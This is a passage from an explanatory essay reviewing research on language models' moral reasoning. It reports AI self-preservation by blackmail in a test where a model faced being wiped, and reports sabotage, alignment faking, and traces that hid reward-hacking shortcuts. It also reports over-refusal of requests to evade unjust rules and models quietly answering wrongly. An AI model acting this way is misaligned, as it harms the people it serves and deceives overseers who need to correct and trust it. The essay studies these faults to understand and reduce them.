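|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | for its *key* | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | *rightfully* convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour | an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

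Across all 30 scenarios, the average rating moved by 2.20 points for people, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. It moved by 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments, so that training had made little difference.

The models may have taken "mosquito" for a misprint, although they had been told that strange wording was not an error. The human averages are an imperfect standard because people disagreed widely about some of the altered scenarios, including the one about prisoners. Still, on any sensible reading, looking for a briefcase's owner is more admirable than looking for its key. GPT-4o-mini evidently judged these sentences by their general resemblance to descriptions of good or bad deeds. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a small, cheap model, and Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that larger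 models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites.

### Edits that change only the form

The opposite fault is to change a verdict when nothing relevant has changed. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) revisits an experiment in which Kazuhiro Takemoto asked language models about a driverless car whose brakes fail. The models had to choose the better of two outcomes, headed "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg changed the headings to "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the order of the outcomes, altered the punctuation and made several other minor edits, producing 16 versions of each of 50,000 dilemmas.

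LLaMa2-7B, a small model from 2023, never gave the same answer to all 16 versions of a dilemma. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from 2024, did so for 12.61 per cent of the dilemmas. Replacing the numbered headings with letters reversed 53 per cent of the smaller model's answers and 20 per cent of the larger one's.

Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in Takemoto's questions. In choices between pets and people, the outcome that favoured the pets was "Case 1" about three-quarters of the time. A model that tended to answer "Case 1" whatever the choice would have appeared to value pets above people.

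Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas. That conclusion fits the small models better than Llama 3.1 70B, whose answers were much steadier on some questions than on others. If each edit had reversed its answers independently, at the rates they measured, only about 2 per cent of the answers would have stayed the same through every edit. They also looked at dilemmas in which the two groups differed in one respect, comparing answers to three versions at a time. Three answers chosen by coin toss would fail to agree 75 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B's answers failed to agree in 16 per cent of choices between people and pets, 22 per cent of choices between more and fewer lives, and 70 per cent of choices between men and women.

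A respondent who saw no reason to save women before men, but had to choose, would also answer arbitrarily. The failures on people versus pets are harder to excuse, because the model usually favored one side and changing a heading or punctuation could still change its answer.

Reversing a question can also change the advice a model gives. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then ran two more studies with 474 and 491 people. The models recommended inaction more often than people did, and most models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no". Someone who asked such a model "Should I tell my friend the truth about his novel?" and then "Should I keep the truth from him?" might get "no" both times, which is opposite advice. PsyPost's *New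 research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o did not show the bias towards "no", so even in 2024 not every model had it.

### A foul smell before the question

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested whether unrelated texts and pictures could affect a model's moral judgments. They collected 30 short texts and 30 pictures, with equal numbers of pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items overall. A text might describe a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put one item before each moral question and measured how the probabilities of the model's possible answers changed.

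Some of the questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant texts lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing the right action by an average of 30 percentage points. Unpleasantness explains less than a third of this drop, because unpleasant texts lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral texts did in any model. Neutral texts, such as an account of getting ready for work, must therefore have produced most of the same drop.

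Emotion mattered more when the models judged other people's behaviour. Gemma 3 4B's probability of calling an everyday action wrong was 48 points higher with unpleasant texts than with no text, and 53 points higher than with neutral texts. On longer dilemmas from Reddit, distractors shifted the probabilities by up to 28 points, but in no consistent direction.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances did not reliably help. Letting Qwen3-4B reason before answering did not reliably help either, perhaps because it predicted what the user would do, as if continuing a story, instead of deciding what was right. After a text about an untidy roommate, its reasoning trace supposed that the user might be in a bad mood and considered what such a person would probably do. Three of the four models in the main experiments were very small, and Shaw and colleagues consistently found weaker effects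 in the fourth, GPT-4.1, so the largest figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

It is not always clear which details of a case are morally irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment that makes the suffering in a case more vivid, or makes the person in need someone close to the decision-maker. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, while a strict utilitarian denies that kinship matters in itself. Changing headings or punctuation is a cleaner test because they don't matter in any moral theory.

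### Agreement for different reasons

Even a model whose verdicts match people's may be responding to something different from what people respond to. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales, and Wu and Dreher compared the ratings with those of two groups of people (125 and 742).

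The models ranked the doctor's character across the four versions much as people did, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 in the comparison with the smaller group, but they explained his behaviour differently. When the doctor reported the fraud, people attributed no more desire to help others to him (a change of −0.01 points) and suspected more hostility towards a colleague (an increase of 0.66 points). All five models attributed a greater desire to help to him, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and little or no more hostility. In four of the five, suspected hostility also had less bearing on judgements of his character than it did for people.

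This shows that similar verdicts are poor evidence of similar reasons, even in models as capable as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since people may be unfairly cynical about whistleblowers and the story doesn't reveal the doctor's real motives.

Hadi Hosseini and colleagues asked several chatbots which of two patients should receive a kidney, and compared their choices with those of hundreds of people in earlier studies. The patients differed in age, number of dependants, health and drinking habits. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) reports that the chatbots tended to fixate on one factor, such as drinking, while people balanced several. The chatbots also almost never chose to flip a coin when they had the option, though people often expressed indecision. Preferring the patient who drinks less could be a response to a reason, since drinking may affect how well a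 transplant works. Confidence in a nearly even case is harder to defend, especially if rewording the question would reverse the choice.

### People's framing effects

Wording affects people's choices too. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that would kill 600 people. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent of respondents preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Training in ethics may not help much. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of a set of dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements roughly as much as other people's.

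People are inconsistent too, so inconsistency alone cannot show that a model does not reason. The kind of inconsistency matters more. Garcia and colleagues found that two GPT-3.5 models, like people, were more reluctant to sacrifice someone by pushing him off a footbridge than by diverting a trolley. We would expect a model that learned from human judgements to pick up this pattern, whether it reflects a bias or a real moral difference. But people do not normally reverse a life-and-death decision because its heading has changed from "Case 1" to "(A)". When a model does, it has not copied a human weakness, and the moral considerations in the question influenced its answer too little to keep a trivial edit from changing it.

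### Picking out what matters

Most of these experiments used cases in which someone had already selected the important facts. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can select those facts themselves. They first used twelve published cases, each a few sentences long. Six models and a group of ordinary people did five tasks for each case, from listing its morally relevant features to saying what other information would be useful. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any task, and GPT-4o did better on four.

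The researchers then wrote twelve new cases, leaving out morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. In one, Julian's grandmother serves him grilled octopus at her eightieth birthday dinner, a week after he read a book about octopus intelligence. The case also describes the tablecloth, the candles and the cocktail glasses. In another, a man must decide whether to switch off his grandmother's life support at her request, and the text mentions that he is gay and that she has blue hair.

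This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the human group at picking out the relevant features. The other three models did about as well as people. The reversal is fairly small, although the paper calls it "striking". Under the statistical model behind the results, an assessor would prefer Claude's list to the human one about 41 per cent of the time, compared with about 53 per cent in the first experiment. The new figures were about 45 per cent for Gemini and about 47 per cent for DeepSeek. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

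The design also favoured the human side, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used each model's first answer. The new cases were unfamiliar as well as cluttered, so either difference could have caused the drop. The assessors also did not rate professional philosophers' answers above those of ordinary people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at this, or perhaps the assessors could not recognise a better answer, in which case their ratings of the models are less reliable too. The experiment gives some evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 lost part of their advantage when the cases had not been simplified for them, but it does not show that they were unable to find what mattered.

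### Marking models against philosophers' rubrics

Untrained assessors are less of a worry if experts decide in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 53 people with training in moral philosophy to write rubrics, or lists of marking criteria, for 1,000 dilemmas. The rubrics contained 23,018 criteria, each weighted from 3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). For the dreadful novel, a rubric might give 3 points for noticing that the friend is about to give up his income, 2 for suggesting a kind way to be honest, and −3 for advising the user to invent praise from a publisher.

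A language model checks whether an answer meets each point in a rubric. An answer that meets every positive point and no negative one scores 100. The rubrics do not require a particular conclusion, and two sets of expert answers that argued for opposite conclusions scored about the same. Larger models did not reliably score higher. Chiu and colleagues judged that even the leading models of 2025 reasoned inadequately about morality and favoured some ethical theories over others.

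Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the benchmark underestimates the models. Lazar is also one of the researchers behind the cluttered cases. They mainly object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers wrote rubrics listing everything a good answer might mention, while the models wrote answers, and even a good answer leaves some of those things out. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases and measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models' rubrics covered.

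| Model | Share of philosophers' rubric captured by the model's rubric (%) | Score for the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

They also argue that many of the philosophers' points were faulty. The instructions called for points that most good answers would include, but some required a particular phrasing or combined several requirements. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 points and proposed new wording for those that broke this rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 44 per cent of the points. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

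Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell whether 60 per cent is good or bad without human answers for comparison, and they are right that the original scores do not show that models reason badly. A rough comparison comes from Chiu and colleagues, who had experts write high-quality answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases. These averaged only 53 and 55 for the two sets. Longer answers tend to meet more points, so this does not prove that models reason better than the experts, but a score of 70 is hard to call a failure when good expert answers average about 54.

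The rise of 18.4 points is weaker evidence, because making a requirement more general nearly always makes it easier to meet, whether the missing detail was a needless demand or the most perceptive part of the rubric. Chiu and colleagues also had experts write deliberately mediocre and poor answers, which the original rubrics distinguished from the good ones. Scoring the same answers with the revised rubrics would be a useful check. If the revised rubrics no longer distinguished the good answers from the others, the rewriting would have removed moral content along with the faults.

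### What the small models show

The small models produced the most puzzling results in Zhu and Lazar's table. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, wrote rubrics that captured more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. On average, the three leading models beat the four small ones by only 3 points at writing rubrics but by 15 points at writing answers. Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, but the rubric task may be too easy to reveal much.

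Writing a rubric may be easy for a model because it can name a task without doing it. About a quarter of the philosophers' points concern how an answer brings different considerations together. A model can capture such a point by writing "the answer should weigh the friend's feelings against his income" without weighing either. Many points, such as identifying who is affected or admitting uncertainty, also apply to almost any dilemma.

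Zhu and Lazar's count of original ideas supports this suspicion. Across 100 cases, they found 5,748 points that appeared only in models' rubrics and 2,542 that appeared only in philosophers'. But 2,559 of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and 829 were about intellectual humility. On points about consequences, duties, rights and roles alone, the models led by only 1,448 to 1,330. Good advice needs practical wisdom and humility, but a model could learn a list of their usual signs without much difficulty.

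Two of the small models were also tested in Shaw and colleagues' experiments. Llama 3.2 3B, whose rubrics captured 81.2 per cent of what the philosophers wrote, became 30 points less likely to do the obviously right thing after an unpleasant but irrelevant text. Gemma 3 4B scored 69.7 for its answers on the original benchmark, almost the same as GPT-5.4, yet an unrelated bad experience made it 48 points more likely to condemn an everyday action. So a model can identify the relevant considerations, and even write a respectable analysis, while its verdicts depend heavily on irrelevant details. The small models' success at listing considerations is very weak evidence that they reason well, and the leading models' slightly greater success is not much stronger evidence.

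None of this shows that the leading models share the small models' faults. But Zhu and Lazar limit their claim to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model could do well on them and still fail when it has to work out what matters or ignore an irrelevant detail.

### Blind refusal

Lazar's group has also found that models tend to refuse when users ask for help getting round a rule, even if the rule is unjust or absurd. The group calls this weakness blind refusal. Suppose a landlord forbids tenants to speak to one another, and a tenant asks how to pass her neighbour a note without the landlord noticing. A model that refuses to help is responding to the existence of the rule and ignoring whether anyone has a duty to obey it.

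This weakens one of Lazar's arguments, that models show normative skill by deciding well which requests to help with. A model that refused everything that looks like rule-breaking would make many of the same decisions, because most requests to evade a rule about poisons or passwords deserve a refusal. Requests to evade unjust rules separate normative skill from blanket refusal, as the sperm donation case separates reasons from wording. But they don't show whether a model fails to recognize that the landlord has no such authority, or recognizes it and refuses because its training rewarded caution. Asking the model to assess the rule before asking for help would help distinguish the two.

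### Results that would move each side

Zhu and Lazar's case would be much weaker if a model's rubric for one dilemma captured nearly as much of the philosophers' rubric for a different dilemma as it did of their rubric for the same one. That would mean the models were mostly listing considerations that suit any dilemma. If the mismatched rubrics captured only 30 per cent, say, then 89 per cent for the matching dilemma would be impressive, and even Mistral 7B's 85.7 per cent would be evidence of real moral knowledge.

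Sceptics should change their minds if the best current models passed the kind of test Haas and colleagues propose, on unpublished cases and with people answering the same questions. Suppose that removing the friend's financial risk changed a model's verdict in 80 per cent of cases like that of the novel, while new headings, a reversed question or a story about a foul smell changed it in 2 per cent. If the corresponding figures for people were 70 and 5 per cent, it would be hard to maintain that people were responding to reasons but the model was responding to wording. A model that did this well only when cases contained little irrelevant detail would still have trouble identifying what matters, and its users would have to do that for it.

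## Do the moral reasons a model has learned govern what it does?

Suppose a model advises against praising the dreadful novel, and drops its objection when the friend's income is no longer at stake but not when irrelevant details change. The income affects its verdict. But the model might give some other reason when it explains its verdict, and it might still praise the novel if a user asked it to write to the friend. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict. Whether the model acts on the verdict is a separate question, about what Lazar calls practical competence.

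### Moral stages and moral ventriloquism

In the 1950s the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began sorting people's moral reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used his scale to compare 13 language models with people. They gave the models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether a man called Heinz may steal a drug he cannot afford in order to save his dying wife. They posed each dilemma in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 answers. The table gives the results, with examples that apply each stage to the dreadful novel.

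| Stage | Example of a reason for not praising the novel | Models (%) | Human adults, roughly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment | He will be furious if he finds out | 0 | 5 |
| 2. Self-interest | He might stop doing me favours | 1 | 10 |
| 3. Expectations | A good friend would be honest | 3 | 15 |
| 4. Rules and order | Nobody could rely on anyone if people lied whenever it suited them | 10 | 50 |
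| 5. Rights and agreements | He has a right to the facts before he gives up his job | 55 | 15 |
| 6. Universal principles | Lying would fail to respect him as a person who runs his own life | 31 | 5 |

Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally leads people to talk that way.

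The researchers cite two further results as evidence that the models' moral talk does not reflect real moral reasoning. First, the models' answers were unusually uniform. Their average stage ranged only from 5.28 for a dilemma about stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem, whereas people often reason at different stages about different dilemmas. Second, some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, showed "moral decoupling": they gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that the researchers thought fitted stage 3 or 4. In most models, though, the reasons and choices were broadly in line, with an overall association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

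The uniformity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a stage describes the type of reason, not its content. A model could appeal to the right to life in Heinz's case and to trust in a case about a broken promise, and score at stage 5 both times, so Kasat and colleagues go too far when they call the answers to different dilemmas "logically indistinguishable". Decoupling is also hard to interpret. Kohlberg scored people's reasons, not their choices, because someone at any stage might decide for or against stealing the drug. A model that talks about human dignity and then advises Heinz not to steal has contradicted itself only if dignity requires the theft, which is debatable.

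Kasat and colleagues also acknowledge that the high scores may only reflect an overlap between what developers reward and what Kohlberg's top stages consist of, since both involve talking about rights and principles. As a partial check, they point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model trained mainly for programming, which they describe as having a sparser moral vocabulary and a lower average stage. But its average of 5.33 was higher than those of six other models, including the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size from the same developer.

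The study shows that models can easily produce lofty moral reasons. If a small model gives them almost every time, they are not evidence of careful thought. The study cannot show whether the reasons influenced the choices, and Kasat and colleagues accept that showing this would require evidence from inside the models.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

A more direct way to test faithfulness is to plant a cause for the model's answer and check whether it appears in the model's explanation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" on a new question and give plausible justifications that left out the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning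 trace 25 per cent of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent of the time.

Most of these questions were factual, but the method would work for moral ones. A researcher could add that the user badly wants permission to praise the novel. If the model changed its verdict and attributed the change entirely to the friend's fragile confidence, that explanation would be a rationalisation. People also rationalise, often without knowing it, so an unfaithful explanation does not by itself set models apart from people. But because models can give unfaithful explanations, a reader cannot take a good explanation as proof that good reasoning produced the verdict.

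A reasoning trace looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards, because the model produces it before the answer and can draw on it. But training can change what a model writes in its trace without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as a reason for not penalising what models write in their traces.

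The shortcuts were ways of getting a task marked as done, but the same thing could happen with moral reasoning. A developer who penalised every trace in which a model considered lying might get a model that lied without first writing about it. Its traces would look more virtuous, which would mislead anyone who used them to judge its character.

Newer models also rely less on written reasoning traces. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's traces less useful for monitoring than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning outside these traces, researchers have to look for moral reasons inside the network.

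### Moral concepts inside models

The directions that Yu and colleagues found, one for each of five moral concerns, are a step towards this. To strengthen a direction and so shift a model's answers, they used simple addition. If h is the list of numbers that represents the activity at one layer of the network, and v is the direction for care, they replaced h with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the change. A positive α increases activity along the care direction and a negative one reduces it.

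A single direction may mix several ideas, so Yu and colleagues also broke the activity into smaller parts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a sum of a few "features" chosen from a very large stock. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. For each moral concern, they picked the features whose directions were closest to the difference between that concern and breaches of convention. They then searched a sample of 50,000 web documents for the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and had GPT-5.1 describe what those passages had in common. Many features were clearly connected to a particular concern. Adding just these features to a model's activity shifted its answers in predictable ways, as adding the broader directions had.

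So moral concepts inside a model can affect what it says. This is good evidence that such models do more than match phrases, but it does not establish that the concepts normally produce the verdicts. Adding activity to a pattern shows what it can do. To find out whether the model normally relies on the pattern, researchers need to remove it and see whether the verdicts change. Sigurd Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon took this approach in 2025, when they disabled groups of artificial neurons to identify those specialised for particular moral concerns. Neither study establishes that a model's written reasons match the concepts it uses internally. Testing this would require, for example, suppressing the representation of the friend's lost income and checking whether both the verdict and the explanation changed.

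Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) traces how a moral consideration in a question affects a model's answer. Purvi Goel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option factual questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about chance. Inside the model, features that detected harm interacted with a feature associated with refusal, and together they reduced the weight the model gave to the correct option. Weakening the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

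These results are preliminary, but they show how a user's bad purpose changed what the model did. However, the model might have been reacting to alarming words, since the experiment did not include harmless statements with similar vocabulary. Its behavior was also not obviously good, because it gave wrong answers when it could have declined to answer, and users who see only a letter as the answer cannot tell that the model has withheld anything.

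### From constitutional AI to Claude's constitution

Developers want models to act on moral reasons as well as state them, and some train models on written principles to achieve this. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such method, constitutional AI. A model first answered a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wireless network. It then criticised its answer using a principle from a short list, and rewrote the answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in reinforcement learning.

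The method made the developers' standards explicit, but it rewarded conformity to them. A model could learn which answers fit the principles without learning the reasons for holding them. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the constitution for earlier Claude models focused on explicit principles and guardrails and left less room for judging each situation.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a very different document, a constitution of about 20,000 words. Anthropic uses it in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*. Anthropic says it wrote the constitution mainly for Claude, to explain the values it wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. The document covers conflicts between values, such as the one between honesty and compassion in the case of the novel. It also has authority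 over the rest of Claude's training. Anthropic may add detailed guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, but it wants Claude to understand that these should never conflict with the constitution as a whole.

The change is based on the assumption that a model which knows the reason for a rule will do better in situations the rule's writers did not foresee. Teachers often assume the same about children. Anthropic has tested this assumption on language models.

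### Teaching Claude why

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional situations where they could reach a goal by doing something clearly wrong. In one, a model reading a company's emails learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs.

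The models often recognised the moral problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one model's reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail". The model then reasoned that the stakes were high because, once wiped, it could no longer pursue the goal it had been given. This looks like a gap between judgement and action, but it could also be a bad judgement, since the model reasoned its way to treating blackmail as a grey area before it acted.

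Kutasov and colleagues trace the behaviour to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools and could only reply. They think that in situations unlike these, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

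They first tried the obvious remedy, training on cases like the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and a wrongful way to achieve it. The researchers collected the model's responses, kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This had surprisingly little effect. They then had the model write new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty, to oppose deception, and to object to unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted these instructions before training. The model still behaved well in the new responses, but it discussed its values and obligations at greater length, whereas before it had often just ignored the temptation.

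Their most successful data instead consisted of conversations in which a user wants something reasonable, could get it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asks the model only for advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote these conversations too. It started from a section of the constitution, drafted a user's request, improved it, and wrote an answer. It then reread the whole conversation alongside that section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better.

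The rates below are averages for Claude Sonnet 4 across three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Approximate size in tokens | Misconduct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Cases like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15 |
| The same kind of cases, with ethical reasoning added | 30 million | 3 |
| More of these | 85 million | 1 |
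| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | 1 |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | 3 million | 19 |

The advice data improved the model's behaviour on the test as much as the largest set of test-like cases did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misconduct, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on test-like cases improved behaviour on the test without a matching improvement in the audit. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

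Kutasov and colleagues suggest that practice in giving advice affected how the model acted because it taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Their data give this some support. The advice cases and the tests had very little wording in common and put the model in different positions, but both posed the moral problem of a worthwhile goal and a wrongful means. A model that had learned to respond to that problem could recognise it in the tests, while one that had only learned to refuse a particular kind of bait would have no basis for refusing a different kind. The result is limited, however, because the model had practised on the same conflict that the tests contained. It is unknown whether advice on a different moral problem, such as loyalty between friends, would have made it less likely to blackmail anyone.

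The fall from 15 to 3 per cent is the best evidence that reasons made a difference, since the cases were alike and the model behaved well in both sets of responses. But the extra instructions also made the model more deferential and more open about its objections, and either change could reduce blackmail without the model better understanding why it is wrong. A useful control would replace the reasons in each answer with irrelevant ones while keeping the advice, length and tone the same. If misconduct fell just as far, the original reasons would not explain the drop.

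### Documents and stories about good AI

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on text that contained no demonstrations to copy. Language models wrote this text, which consisted of documents explaining the constitution and fictional stories about AI characters who live up to it. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but training on a large set of the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning continued to behave better than the others throughout it.

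Models that knew the constitution better also gave answers to open questions that were more in keeping with it, and they blackmailed less often. This counts against the idea that they had only memorised the document, although it is a correlation across experimental models, some of which had trained on more text.

The stories describe their characters' thoughts as well as their actions, so they could teach reasons. About 12,000 of them also portrayed what the researchers called good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have had the same effect. If any such stories would, the model may have learned what sort of character it is supposed to be, and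 its reasons may follow from that character.

They also found that the models, even Claude Opus 4.5, answered differently when asked "what does Claude think?" than when asked "what do you think?" A model can evidently learn a lot about a virtuous character without fully identifying with it.

### How widely good conduct spreads

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey, who works at the same company, gave a less hopeful assessment. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AIs attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

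The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kutasov and colleagues' own first attempt at training generalised poorly, and they warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar cases, so only the later models' scores are evidence of wider learning. Even those scores come from one family of fictional situations that researchers now know well.

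There is also hopeful evidence from a broader set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But existing benchmarks already measure these faults well, and an agent can improve its method only where it has a score to improve. Lindsey's remark applies most to character, which is supposed to guide conduct in situations that nobody has thought of measuring.

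A model's pattern of success across different cases is more informative about its moral reasoning than any single score. A model that has learned why blackmail is wrong should also be less willing to threaten someone with a bad reference or leak a rumour for advantage. It should still be willing to report a crime to the police, even if the criminal objects. Published results rarely include cases like reporting a crime, so it is hard to tell from them whether a model understands why blackmail is wrong or has become overcautious in general.

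### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can make it behave badly in others. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with programming and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humanity, praised tyrants and gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the same questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

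A control experiment kept the flawed code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The effect almost disappeared. Since the code was the same, the model's behaviour must have depended on whether supplying it betrayed the user.

Other researchers soon found the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that it could also occur in more realistic training. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to share its developers' aims. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct did not develop.

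On one reading, these results show that models have a general grasp of good and bad. Flawed code and praise for tyrants share no vocabulary. If training a model on flawed code leads it to praise tyrants, the network must represent something that connects the two, and the most obvious candidate is that both are wrong. The effect of permission fits this reading well, because permission often changes whether an act is wrong. If a model had learned morality as a list of separate verdicts, the training would have made it worse at programming and left its other behavior unchanged.

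On another reading, the model has learned to play a different character. Pretraining teaches a network to continue text by many kinds of writer, including fictional villains, and later training makes one helpful character much more likely than the rest. New examples can undo this. Suppose the network starts out treating the assistant as helpful with probability 0.99 and malicious with probability 0.01. A malicious assistant would hide a flaw in half of its programs, and a helpful one would leave a flaw in 1 per cent by mistake. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability of the malicious character to

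(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

and a second raises it to about 0.96. If the user had asked for a flaw, both characters would supply one, and the probability would stay at 0.01. Fine-tuning does not literally carry out this calculation, but it could have a similar effect. The malicious character then brings its opinions about tyrants with it.

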